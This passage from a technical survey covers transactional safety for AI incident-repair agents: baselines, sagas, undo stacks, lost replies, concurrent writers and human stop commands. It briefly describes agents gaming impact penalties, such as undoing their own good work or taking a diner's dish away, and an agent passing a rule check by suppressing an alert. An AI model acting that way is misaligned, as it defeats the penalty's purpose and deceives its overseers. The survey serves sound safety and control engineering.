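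A penalty needs a baseline, and this research covers three. The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would follow if the agent did nothing from this point on, given everything it has done so far.

The starting-state baseline gives an agent an incentive to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one test, a diner is about to eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt, and the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish away. The inaction baseline removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. If its task is to save a vase from falling off the belt, it can collect its reward and then put the vase back to avoid a penalty, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

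The same differences matter for repairs. The first two rows below show the cases already described. In the third, an earlier repair lowered severity to 8, and a second repair raises it to 12.

| Case | Severity at start of transaction | If the agent had never acted | If it does nothing from now on | After the repair | Starting state (TNR) | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
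| Fault is growing | 15 | 20 | 20 | 17 | Undo | Keep | Keep |
| System is healing | 15 | 8 | 8 | 12 | Keep | Undo | Undo |
| Second repair | 8 | 20 | 8 | 12 | Undo | Keep | Undo |

Under the inaction baseline, an agent that has done some good is then allowed to do almost as much harm, like the agent that puts the vase back. The stepwise baseline gives the sensible answer in all three cases, but it can miss delayed harm. If the first repair introduced the aggressive retry settings, the coming collapse is part of what happens "if the agent does nothing from now on". Later comparisons won't count it against the agent, so the agent has to forecast the collapse when it first changes the settings.

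Later work still needed a baseline. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but they had to work out which tasks would have become impossible anyway. miclchen contrasts this line of research, which trains agents to prefer reversible actions, with systems such as STRATUS, which control what an agent's actions can do. STRATUS also needs a baseline to decide which repairs to keep.

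### Estimating what would have happened

TNR uses the starting state as its baseline because an agent can measure it, while nobody can measure how the same system would have fared at the same moment without the repair.

In a laboratory, researchers can rerun a failure. Tian and colleagues reran theirs without a repairer, though chance alone could still move their result by about seven points. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, used reruns to test repairs to the reinforcement learning of a language model. They injected faults into training runs, had an agent change the settings, trained again, and compared the two runs on a severity score that measures how far a run departs from healthy training.

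The score improved in 46 percent of cases. The median repaired run was about 6 percent worse than the run it was meant to fix, and for faults in the reward signal the median was 63 percent worse. If scores vary from run to run, a repair with no effect would also improve the score about half the time, so the 46 percent is weak evidence that the repairs helped overall. Repeating the faulty runs without a repair would show how much of the difference is chance.

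An operator can't rerun a real outage without the agent, but can sometimes approximate the comparison. If a service has ten copies, the agent can repair five and compare them with the rest. This works for a bad release but not for a shared database, because repairing the database affects all ten copies. The two groups can also affect each other, because a load balancer may send more traffic to the copies that respond faster.

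Simulation could also provide an inaction baseline. GuardedAct's simulator replays the last five minutes of measurements and projects the effects of a repair 60 seconds ahead. Cai and colleagues compare this projection with the level before the action, but it could instead be compared with a second simulation run without the repair. That baseline would be only as accurate as the simulator.

The agent could also extend the recent trend. If severity has risen by one point a minute, it might expect 20 in five minutes and keep a repair that ends at 17. But trends are least reliable at the start of an incident. The background noise in Clark and colleagues' tests consists of brief disturbances that clear up without help, such as a crashed pod that Kubernetes replaces. Their metastable failure also begins with a brief disturbance, but the failure does not clear up without help. In the first minute,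 both can produce the same slow responses and failed requests, although waiting is the best repair for the background noise and only prolongs the outage in a metastable failure.

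## Undoing a failed repair

The proof of Transactional No-Regression assumes that undo returns the system to exactly the state it was in at the checkpoint. The agent can do this for a text file by keeping a copy and putting it back. A live service is harder to restore because customers place orders while the agent works, and other companies' systems act on whatever the service sends them. Database researchers had the same problem in the 1980s and gave up on exact restoration for long jobs.

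### Sagas

A database usually makes a transaction all-or-nothing by locking the data it touches until the transaction finishes. That works for a bank transfer that takes milliseconds. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, considered jobs that take hours or days, such as processing claims at an insurance company. Everyone else who needs the locked data has to wait for these jobs to finish. Long jobs also cause more deadlocks, in which transactions block one another. According to one analysis the paper cites, deadlocks grow with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so a job ten times as large would deadlock 10,000 times as often.

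They proposed splitting the job into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits and releases its locks immediately. Each short transaction T comes with a compensating transaction C that cancels its effect. The database then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

*T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ*  or  *T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁*

Garcia-Molina and Salem called such a job a saga. Their example is a trip with several flights. Suppose a flight has 80 bookings and the saga adds one, making 81. Three other people then book, making 84, and the saga fails on a later flight. Restoring the old value of 80 would erase the other three bookings from the count. The compensation instead subtracts one, leaving 83, which is correct but differs from the 80 bookings when the saga began. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* states the general rule that compensation guarantees a consistent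 state, which may differ from the one the database would have reached if the transaction had never run.

Companies now sell sagas as a product. *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows* (Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau) describes the version offered by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. In its example, a program transfers money between two banks. If the second bank rejects the deposit, the program returns the money to the account at the first.

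The step that failed may also need compensation, because a payment provider can take the money and then crash before replying. Compensations can fail too. Cloudflare's software retries a failing compensation up to a set limit, then records the rollback as failed and skips the remaining compensations. The hand-written code that Kavitha and colleagues show for comparison alerts an engineer and continues with the rest. Stopping leaves more of the job's effects in place, while continuing may run a compensation that relied on the failed one. Bindschaedler's repair system also alerts an operator, and it never tries to compensate for a failed compensation. Transactional No-Regression has no procedure for a failed compensation because it assumes that its undo runs once and succeeds.

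### Rewind, repair, replay

Restoring a backup brings back an earlier state but loses everything that has happened since. To try to avoid that loss, Brown and Patterson (2003) built an undo system for an email server, described in *Undo for Operators*. It was meant mainly for mistakes by the people who run the server. Brown and Patterson cite studies that attribute roughly 20 to 50 percent of outages to such mistakes.

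Their method has three steps. Rewind returns all stored data, including the operating system, to a snapshot from before the damage. Repair lets the operator change anything. Replay then runs the users' recorded requests again on the repaired system. If a badly configured spam filter has been discarding mail since yesterday, the operator rewinds to before the problem began, fixes the filter and replays the mail deliveries.

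Rewind restores the stored data without interpreting it, so it also removes corruption that nobody has noticed. Replay repeats users' requests instead of copying the later data forward, which would bring the damage back. A program in front of the mail server records each request as one of 13 kinds of action, such as "delete this message", and replay carries out the request under the new settings.

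Replay can change what users have already seen. For example, a message that someone read yesterday may be missing afterward because the repaired filter now blocks it. The system therefore keeps a fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the result of the replay. If something has disappeared or changed, the system puts a message in the user's mailbox explaining why.

Effects on people outside the system are harder to undo. If the server has told a sender that a message was undeliverable, replay must not deliver it, because the sender may have already reacted in ways the system can't detect. Brown and Patterson delay the final rejection notice, typically by four hours, and meanwhile tell the sender that the server will keep trying. An operator who corrects the mistake in that time can still get the mail delivered.

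The prototype took about 25,000 lines of code, roughly half of them specific to email. It also required every request to pass through one well-defined entry point. Brown and Patterson rolled the whole service back as a single unit, but they expected services that share data across machines to need more sophisticated techniques. An online shop built from dozens of microservices is one such service.

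### The undo stack in STRATUS

STRATUS restores much less. It puts back only the Kubernetes objects that the agent changed, such as a service's declaration, and leaves the disks alone. Before a write command runs, STRATUS requires it to have a matching undo. It refuses commands that have none or, as with file deletion, substitutes a recoverable version. It then records the command on a stack, with the object's type and saved state. If the transaction aborts, the undo agent takes the entries off the stack, newest first, and gives each saved state to Kubernetes, whose controllers change the system to match it.

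Chen and colleagues give an example in which the stack holds a deleted pod and two successive edits to a service called geo. The edits must be undone in reverse order. Suppose the first raised a memory limit from 1 to 2 gigabytes and the second raised it from 2 to 4, so the saved values are 1 and 2. Undoing the newer edit first sets the limit to 2 and then to the original 1. Undoing the older edit first sets it to 1 and then back to 2, which leaves the first edit in place.

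The timestamps in the example show that such a change can last for several minutes. The agent made its three changes in about two and a half minutes. The first undo came nearly three minutes later, and the last came 20 seconds after that.

The undo agent follows the stack mechanically. Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model chooses which actions to undo, so that the agent could keep the useful part of a failed attempt. But the result would be a mix of old and new settings that may never have existed before, so the agent could not rely on the severity measured at the checkpoint and would have to measure again.

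Even the full stack doesn't restore the exact state. When STRATUS undoes the deletion of a pod, Kubernetes starts a new pod from the old declaration, and whatever the old pod held in memory is lost. The difference can matter, since replacing pods made the injected faults disappear in the ITBench tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that application data and interactions with outside systems may need compensating actions, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

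### Four classes of action

Bindschaedler makes the type of undo part of each action's definition. His system sorts actions into four classes.

| Class | How the system recovers if the action fails or the transaction aborts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restartable | It runs the action again | Restart a service |
| Reversible | It applies a fixed inverse | Add three copies of a service; remove three |
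| Compensatable | It runs a compensation that the plan had to include | Drain traffic away from a service; restore the traffic |
| Irreversible | It cannot | Delete a database table |

The agent can choose from seven actions, none of them irreversible. An irreversible action runs only if a human operator authorises it through a separate channel. An organisation can add its own actions, but it must supply each action's class, its inverse or compensation, and the resources to lock.

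A restart is safe to repeat, but it can't be undone, and the requests it cut off can't be brought back. Strictly speaking, then, no transaction that includes a restart can meet the assumption of faithful undo. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on circumstances. Removing three copies of a service is reversible if the copies store no data of their own, but not if each holds unsaved data in memory. Brown and Patterson had already said in an earlier paper, *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, that it is difficult to distinguish changes a system can recover from and changes it can't.

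### What the checkpoint leaves out

A checkpoint covers only the data somebody chose to copy. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simple checkpoint system for agents that write software. Before any command that might change the project, the system copies the whole 250-megabyte folder. If the command ends with an error, the system restores the copy. It did so correctly in all 20 tests, and the copying lengthened a software installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds.

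The method works for local files, but Yan points out that restoring a file copy can't undo a request already sent over the network. If an agent rents a cloud server and its next step fails, restoring the folder leaves the server running and the bill growing. The agent has to send a second request to shut the server down. Yan's system also relies on the error code to detect failure. A command that successfully deletes the wrong file reports no error, so the system keeps the change and deletes the copy.

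Exact undo may be the wrong goal when data arrives after the checkpoint. Suppose an agent upgrades a shop's database at two o'clock, finds at ten past that errors have risen, and aborts. The shop has taken 400 orders in those ten minutes. Restoring the two o'clock copy would undo the upgrade exactly but lose all 400 orders. Reversing only the upgrade would keep them, but the database would no longer match the checkpoint. Brown and Patterson's replay could in principle restore the old database and then add the orders, provided it did not charge the customers' cards again.

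The proof of Transactional No-Regression could do with a weaker assumption here. When a transaction aborts, the proof uses only one fact about the restored state, namely that its severity is no higher than at the start. Exact restoration could therefore give way to a simpler condition:

*µ(after undo) ≤ µ(start)*

A compensation can satisfy this condition, and the agent can check whether it has. But the check can't guarantee that the condition will be met, because it runs after the compensation, and an agent that finds severity still too high has no second undo. The condition also misses any damage that the severity score doesn't measure. For example, 400 missing orders might not raise the score at all.

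### Losing the means of undo

Undo also fails if the repair destroys the backup. If a hosting service stores a database's snapshots on the same volume as the database, an agent that deletes the volume to clear a fault also deletes the snapshots. Moving files to a backup volume, as STRATUS does, has a similar weakness. The agent can reverse each move at first, but not after a later command wipes the backup volume.

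An undo can itself be irreversible. In the storage system that Brown and Patterson used, restoring an old snapshot erased all the later ones, so an operator who rewound too far could not have come back. Brown and Patterson wrote a routine that copied the old snapshot over the present state and kept the later snapshots. It was slower than the built-in restore, but it allowed an operator to reverse the undo.

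A database can reverse an ordinary unfinished transaction from its log, but undoing a saga requires running its compensating transactions, so a crash that destroys their code can leave the saga half done. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest that a saga's first transaction should store the code for all the others in the database, where the normal recovery process protects it. The equivalent precaution for a repair agent is to write the checkpoints and undo commands to storage that the agent's own credentials can't delete.

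### When the reply gets lost

An agent has to know whether an action happened before it can undo it or safely repeat it. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $1,200. The service charges the card, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the request had never reached the service. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice. If it assumes nothing happened, it may abort the transaction without refunding the customer.

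*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with such lost replies. The main experiment used 12 tasks on simulated services, including payments, database changes and customer records. Two small open language models from Meta's Llama family attempted each task 20 times in each of two agent frameworks, giving 960 trials for each recovery method. Each trial paired a normal run with one in which the service made the change but its reply was lost, to distinguish agents that can't do the task from agents that can't recover. The benchmark also logs every change, because a final state that looks correct can hide a duplicate.

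The agents completed 84 percent of the normal runs. In the trials where they had completed the normal run, they recovered from the lost reply 47 percent of the time. The simplest recovery method, repeating a failed call up to three times, duplicated an effect in 512 of 960 trials, or 53 percent.

Whether a trial produced a duplicate depended mostly on the service, so a different mix of services would have given a very different figure from 53 percent. In five tasks the service had no protection against repeats, and all 400 trials produced a duplicate. In a task that changed the structure of a database, no trials did, because the database rejected the same change the second time. A second method attached an idempotency key to each request, a label that lets a service detect a repeat. This reduced the duplicates only to 436, because just three of the 12 services checked the keys.

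More capable models did no better. With simple retries, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash duplicated an effect in 315 of 480 trials and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 246. The most effective remedy was to change the services. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services check the keys, the duplicates disappeared and these two models recovered in 97 percent of the trials they could complete normally.

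Many Kubernetes repairs are safe to repeat even without keys, because they specify the desired result. Telling Kubernetes twice to run eight copies of a service has the same effect as telling it once. A command to add three copies changes the count each time it runs, and so does its undo. Suppose a service has five copies, the agent asks for three more, and the reply gets lost. The agent then aborts and removes three. This leaves five copies if the addition worked, but only two if it didn't, in which case the undo has damaged a service that the original action never changed.

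Setting the number back to the recorded five would avoid that mistake, because it works whether or not the agent's own change took effect. But it would also overwrite any changes other programs have made since, which the airline saga must not do. If traffic has risen and another program has increased the copies to ten, the undo halves the service's capacity. Subtracting preserves other programs' changes, but the agent must know whether its own change took effect. A service could solve both problems by accepting an undo that names the original request and does nothing if that request never took effect. The service would also have to record the cancellation so that it can ignore the original request if it arrives late.

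Checking before a retry can also fail if the first request arrives late. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent may correctly find no charge on the account while the first request is still on its way. If the agent then charges the card again, both requests go through. Finding no charge proves that the first request failed only if the service guarantees a maximum delay and the agent waits that long before checking. The reply to a compensation can also be lost, so a refund may leave the agent as uncertain as the charge did. Zhu and colleagues tested several recovery strategies on 37 simulated cases, and the four best each confirmed a safe completion in 28. A strategy that can't confirm the outcome should report it as unknown or hand the case to a person.

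Checking still raised recovery after a lost reply from 43 to 75 percent on four of the UndoBench tasks. It helped less when the failure came halfway through a change. In those trials, simple retries never worked, and checking worked 26 percent of the time, all in one task. In that task, the agent could see that the new version of a program was already installed, so it only had to switch the traffic over. In another task, which used the version-control program Git, the interrupted command had left a lock file that the agent had no permitted way to remove.

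### Holding back what cannot be undone

Some newer systems, including Cordon, delay irreversible actions until the rest of the transaction has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails the customer. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that states, among other things, whether the tool's effects are reversible. Atomix makes the reservations immediately but holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations, perhaps for a fee, and discards the email.

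Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 transactions that were due to abort, so their emails should never have been sent. Atomix sent none of them. A saga with compensation sent 400, since no compensation can recall an email, and a system that restarted from checkpoints sent 200. In a second set of transactions that were meant to succeed, every method delivered all 500 emails. But when the researchers gave the email tool the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. The protection therefore depends on developers describing every tool correctly.

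Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Atomix doesn't check whether an action is sensible, and it can't control calls that bypass its adapters. The prototype runs as a single process, and they don't claim that an action will happen exactly once if machines in a distributed system crash. A transaction with two irreversible actions can also end half finished, because Atomix has to release them one after the other and the second may fail. No system of this kind can prevent that unless the outside services cooperate.

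Few repairs can wait until the commit. A notice to customers can, and so can the deletion of old data after a move to a new database. But the severity test does not cover actions that wait. Under Transactional No-Regression, the agent would measure severity, decide to commit and only then delete the old data. If the deletion broke something, the test would already be over and the agent could not undo it.

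The system in *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) checks every proposed action, including compensations that undo earlier actions, against a set of written rules. It rejects a compensation that would leave other work without something it depends on, such as cancelling a reservation that goods already shipped still rely on. It also rejects a repair that deletes the evidence of a problem unless it can confirm that the problem is gone, so an agent can't pass the check by suppressing the alert. In a small trial with four language models, the system rejected 16 of 40 repairs proposed partway through a task and accepted the rest. Chang and Geng prove that no action that breaks the rules can take effect, but they make no claim about hazards the rules leave out.

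### When the settings recover and the system does not

An agent can restore every setting it changed and still leave the system in collapse. This can happen in the metastable failure described earlier, which Clark and colleagues produced with up to 30 retries per call and 3,000 requests a second.

Suppose the hotel-booking application can answer 6,000 calls a second within its 50-millisecond limit. At 3,000 requests a second, it uses half its capacity, and callers rarely need to retry. Then a brief burst of other work on the processors cuts its capacity to 2,000. Calls begin to miss the limit, and the callers send them again. If every attempt fails, each request turns into 31 calls, and the load climbs toward 93,000 calls a second. When the burst ends, capacity returns to 6,000, but the load is now more than 15 times that. Nearly every call still times out, and the timeouts produce more calls.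 With the same settings and number of customers, the application can be working normally or in collapse, depending on what happened a few minutes earlier.

Now suppose the agent caused the burst, for instance by turning on detailed logging. It detects the rise in severity, aborts and turns the logging off. Every setting is back to its checkpoint value, but the flood of retries continues because the undo stack stores settings, not calls already in progress. Severity stays above its starting level, so even the weaker condition on undo fails. If the aggressive retry settings were in place before the checkpoint, a faithful undo also leaves them in place, and they keep the collapse going.

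The agent needs a new repair for the system to recover. It could turn off the retries, which would bring the load back to 3,000 calls a second once the backlog had cleared. Or it could limit incoming traffic, which Bindschaedler lists as a use for one of his seven actions. To guarantee recovery even if every attempt failed at first, it would have to admit no more than 6,000 ÷ 31, or about 193 requests a second, and turn away 94 percent of customers until the calls began to succeed.

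To choose either repair, the agent must first recognise the loop. The agents that Clark and colleagues tested reliably found the fault in the application's settings, but none identified both that fault and the resource shortage that interacted with it. In one run, Codex found the shortage and dismissed the application fault as a side effect. An agent with that diagnosis might add processors and leave all 30 retries in place for the next burst.

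## Other writers, stale information and interrupted repairs

An exact undo restores the old settings even if someone else has since improved them. The proof of Transactional No-Regression avoids this problem by assuming a single writer, but real systems have many. An agent's information can also go out of date while it plans, and a crash or a person can stop it halfway through a repair.

### What the lock covers

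STRATUS relies on a readers-writer lock, which allows any number of simultaneous readers but gives a writer exclusive access. Chen and colleagues implement the writer's side with a scheduler, an ordinary program rather than a language model, that decides which agent runs next. Only the mitigation and undo agents may write, and the scheduler never runs them at the same time.

The lock applies only to STRATUS's own agents, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of a procedure for concurrent writers as a limitation. An autoscaler (a program that adds or removes copies of a service as traffic changes), a release system and an engineer at a terminal can all write without acquiring the lock. STRATUS can't lock out every other writer, because a repair on Kubernetes takes effect only when the controllers act on the new declaration, and a lock that stopped the controllers would also stop the repair.

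Human teams can handle this by letting only the operations team modify the system during an incident, as recommended in *Managing Incidents*, another chapter of Google's reliability handbook. To apply this rule to an agent, an operator would have to pause releases and autoscaling for the services under repair, and accept the risk that traffic rises while the autoscaler is off.

### An undo that erases a fix

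Suppose a payment service is failing because its declaration contains the wrong database address. The agent suspects a memory shortage, while an engineer finds the real cause.

| Time | Event | Memory limit | Database address | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The agent takes the lock and saves the declaration | 1 GB | Wrong | 15 |
| 2:01 | The agent raises the memory limit | 2 GB | Wrong | 15 |
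| 2:03 | The engineer corrects the address, and the copies begin to restart | 2 GB | Correct | 17 |
| 2:04 | The agent measures 17, which is above 15, and aborts | 2 GB | Correct | 17 |
| 2:05 | The undo agent puts the saved declaration back | 1 GB | Wrong | 15 |

The agent followed TNR throughout. Its undo restored the checkpoint exactly, and visible severity never rose above 15. But if the agent had done nothing, the service would have recovered once the copies restarted. The engineer may now conclude that the address was not the problem and look elsewhere. Database researchers call this kind of overwritten change a lost update.

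The undo agent could have restored only the memory limit, but that would not help if both writers had edited the same setting. A safer method is to have Kubernetes reject the undo if anyone has edited the object since the agent did. Kubernetes can check this because it gives every object a version number that changes with each edit. In the example, Kubernetes would have rejected the undo, and the agent would have had to call a person. The transaction would then have ended in neither a commit nor a full undo, and the proof does not cover that case.

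Two writers can also interfere without editing the same object. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a live Kubernetes cluster, where a faulty release had left three services on a bad version. One agent listed the affected services and set out to repair them. Meanwhile, a second agent prepared a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later receive a small share of real traffic. It built the canary from the service's current version, which was still the bad one. The first agent then repaired the three services on its list, which did not include the canary because the agent had made the list before the canary existed.

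Both agents reported success but left the canary on the bad version. The canary had no running copies yet, so it set off no alert, and a severity score based on alerts would not have changed. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have ended up on the good version.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of October 19, 2025, DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to a conflict between two automated writers, both programs that maintain the service's DNS records, which tell other computers where to find it.

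One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three others, the Enactors, each picked up the latest plan and applied it to one endpoint (a network name for the service) after another. They worked independently so that the system could survive the loss of one. The failure went as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied and started work. Unusual delays held it up.
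2. The Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied the newest one to every endpoint and then began deleting plans that were much older.
3. The delayed Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and overwrote the newest plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and all the endpoint's addresses disappeared.

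New connections failed immediately, at 11:48 p.m. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the damage. Engineers identified the DNS fault after 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Other services took much longer to recover, and the event lasted until 2:20 p.m. the next day. The program that manages physical servers for new virtual machines could not clear its backlog because tasks kept timing out and rejoining the queue. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

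Each change to an endpoint was a transaction, and an Enactor had to wait while another was changing the same endpoint. But an Enactor checked for a newer plan only once, before its first transaction. Comparing plan ages inside each transaction would have stopped the old plan at step 3.

The Enactor acted on stale information only after an unusual delay, but an agent built on a language model has such a delay in every repair. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model reasons for seconds to minutes, while the action it chooses takes milliseconds. Other writers can change the system many times between the agent's last check and its next command.

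### Locks and their costs

Bindschaedler uses conflict keys, which name what a transaction touches: a service, a namespace (a named section of the cluster) or, rarely, the whole cluster. Transactions with no key in common can run at the same time, whereas a single lock for the whole system would make unrelated repairs wait for each other while the agents compute their next steps. A transaction that needs several keys takes them in a fixed order, so two transactions can't deadlock. In a small test with five independent actions, running them at the same time cut the total time from 510 to 102 milliseconds.

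The keys must be neither too broad nor too narrow. Atomix uses similar labels, and Mohammadi and colleagues say that overly broad labels only reduce how much can run at once, while narrow or missing labels allow conflicts.

Conflict keys also break the TNR proof if severity remains a single number for the whole system. Suppose an incident begins at severity 15, and one agent starts the good upgrade described earlier, which raises severity to 22 before lowering it to 11. A second agent starts repairing another service during the peak and records 22 as its baseline. The upgrade finishes, lowering severity to 11, and then the second repair raises it to 20. The second agent commits because 20 is below its baseline of 22, even though the incident began at 15. Measuring severity separately for each service would prevent this, but it would miss harm that a repair does to other services.

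The canary case needs locks on what agents read as well as what they write. Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials of each pair. In the table, a speed above 1 means the pair finished sooner than if the agents had worked one after the other.

| Method | Time in the canary case | Canary's final version | Average speed over ten pairs |
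|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Good | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Bad | About 1.5 |
| Lock everything read or written | 53.1 s | Good | 1.04 |
| Check for conflicts, restart the losing agent | 63.7 s | Good | 0.93 |
| Notify the affected agent | 32.8 s | Good | 1.4 |

Without coordination, only 13 percent of trials ended correctly. Locks saved almost no time because agents read widely before they act and lock what they read. Locking also caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, each of which forced an agent to start again. Restarting after a conflict was even slower and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text by which model use is billed).

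Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, uses the last method. It tells an agent when something the agent has read changes, and the agent's language model decides which actions to redo. The model misjudged the notice in five of 100 trials. Lyu and colleagues prove that the result matches some one-at-a-time order, but their proof assumes that the model judges correctly. The TNR proof needs no such assumption about the model. CoAgent also sees only changes made through its own tools, so it would miss changes an engineer makes at a terminal.

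### Stale information that does no harm

A remedy with less overhead is to check for changes at the moment the agent writes. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, call such a check a commit guard. "Commit" here means applying a single change, not the decision at the end of a TNR transaction. They tested guards on 16 database operations, such as restarting a failed job or granting a role, while another writer changed the data just before the agent's change took effect.

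Only some of those changes mattered. Suppose an agent is about to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. If an edit to the snapshot's record shows that it now fails validation, the agent must stop. If the edit only updates an audit field, the agent can safely publish. Either edit raises the record's version number from 17 to 18, so the agent can't tell from the number alone whether to stop.

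| Guard | Blocks the agent's change if | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Global epoch | Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| Version | The record has changed | 80% |
| Predicate | A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% |

None of the three guards let an unsafe change through in these trials, while 45.5 percent of unguarded changes were unsafe. The 80 percent figure depends on the mix of cases that Zheng and colleagues chose, so it doesn't predict how often a version guard would block harmless cases in a real system. A version guard would certainly block some harmless cases on Kubernetes, because an object's version number also changes when a controller updates the count of healthy copies. An undo that runs only if that number is unchanged would often be blocked unnecessarily.

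The delayed Enactor checked first and wrote in a separate step. When the other writer made a change between the two steps, this method was as unsafe as not checking at all. When the timing was left to chance, it was unsafe in at most 0.2 percent of attempts, which may be why such a fault can go unnoticed for a long time.

A predicate guard protects only against the hazards its conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards outside those conditions, and the guard missed all five. The other two guards caught three of them. One hazard that no guard caught was deleting a file just after another job had begun to depend on it. Adding a check for dependent jobs did not help when the two changes overlapped. The deletion was safe in all 100 overlapping trials only when both writers first took the same lock, which again requires the other writer's cooperation.

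For a rollback, the predicate might be that the service is still running release 7 and its error rate is still above the SLO. Kubernetes records the release and the monitoring system records the error rate, so no single write can check both. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar split, in which a separate service held the permissions, and found that 9.1 percent of the changes were unsafe.

The program that runs the agent should also keep track of the version number itself. When the language models supplied it, they sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had been shown, and 4.9 percent of decisions led to an unsafe change. A blocked agent also needs to be told which condition failed and its current value. Agents given this information tried the unsafe action again 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for agents that were told only that the version had changed and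 then read an outdated copy of the data.

Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose recording each task's footprint, which is everything it reads and writes. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. An abort then reverses only the failed task's changes and the work of tasks that relied on them. In the payment example, the record would show that the agent changed only the memory limit, so the undo would leave the engineer's address alone.

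This is still a proposal, and complete records of what an agent reads are hard to get. An agent doesn't declare in advance what it will read, and recording everything it sees would produce conflicts over facts it never used. Lyu and colleagues cite a tracker that missed 74 percent of agents' reads on a coding benchmark.

### When the agent crashes

Suppose an agent crashes during the good upgrade, just after stopping every copy of the service. Severity is at 22, on the hidden path, and no agent is left to install the new version or undo the change. Kubernetes won't restart the copies, because the declared number of copies is now zero.

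The crashed agent also still holds the lock. An operator could let locks expire after a few minutes so that another agent can take over. But the first agent may be slow rather than crashed, and if it resumes, it will act like the delayed Enactor. To prevent that, the system could number the locks in order and refuse any write that carries an old number.

Databases recover from crashes with a write-ahead log, a record on durable storage that the database writes before it makes the change itself. Bindschaedler applies the idea to repairs. A small trusted program, the only part of his system that can change the live services, logs the start of each transaction, each completed action and the final outcome. For the interrupted upgrade, the log might read:

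- Start: upgrade from release 7 to release 8, currently three copies
- Completed: stop all copies

When the trusted program restarts, it finds a transaction with no outcome. It can either undo the work by restoring release 7 with three copies, or finish it by installing release 8 and starting three copies.

A crash can also happen after an action but before the log records it. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agent systems, addresses this by marking each logged action as incomplete or complete. From an incomplete entry alone, the recovery program can't tell whether the action took effect, just as an agent can't when it loses a reply.

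The recovery program shouldn't rely on the language model for a record of the interrupted repair. Mraz and colleagues note that a restarted agent has lost its earlier reasoning and may choose different actions. Bindschaedler's agents submit the full list of actions in advance, so an ordinary program can finish an interrupted repair. If an agent instead chooses each command after seeing the result of the previous one, the log doesn't list the remaining steps, and the program can only undo the work.

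Recovery can also come too late. If an engineer has already restarted the service by hand, an automatic reversal may erase that fix, as in the payment example. The recovery program should check whether anyone else has changed the service and, if so, ask a person what to do.

### When a person stops the agent

Stopping an agent mid-repair can leave the system in the same condition as a crash would. The table shows what happens to the two upgrades from earlier if a person stops the agent just after it shuts down all the copies.

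| Repair | Severity if everything stays as it is | If the agent's changes are undone | If the repair is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good upgrade | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Faulty upgrade | 24 | 15 | 30 |

The person usually can't tell which upgrade it is, so undo is the best default. But it is the wrong choice if the person stopped the agent to make the repair by hand and has already started, or if the undo is causing the damage, for example by restoring an old database over new orders.

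A stop command should therefore first cut off the agent's write access, without waiting for the language model. The trusted program should then show the person what the agent has changed and offer to undo it. If nobody answers within a minute or two and nobody else has edited the same objects, the program can undo the changes itself. Bindschaedler's transactions already specify in advance whether, after a partial failure, to roll back, run compensations, or stop without reversing anything. He recommends stopping without reversing anything for diagnostic work, but doing so in the middle of an upgrade would leave the service with no copies.

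Stopping the agent doesn't immediately stop the system from changing. If the agent has just set a Kubernetes service to run zero copies, the controllers will keep shutting copies down after the agent has stopped. Only another write that restores the old number will stop them. A stop command that blocked every write, including that one, could therefore make the outage worse.

AWS engineers had to disable an automatic failover system during the October outage. Health checks were failing on new machines whose network settings had not yet arrived, and the system responded by taking healthy load-balancing capacity out of service. The engineers disabled it at 9:36 a.m., which let the healthy machines return, and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after the underlying fault had cleared.

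After a stop, the lock should pass to the person who gave the command. Otherwise the detection agent may notice that the service is still failing and start a new repair while the person is working on it.

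## Checking a repair before it runs

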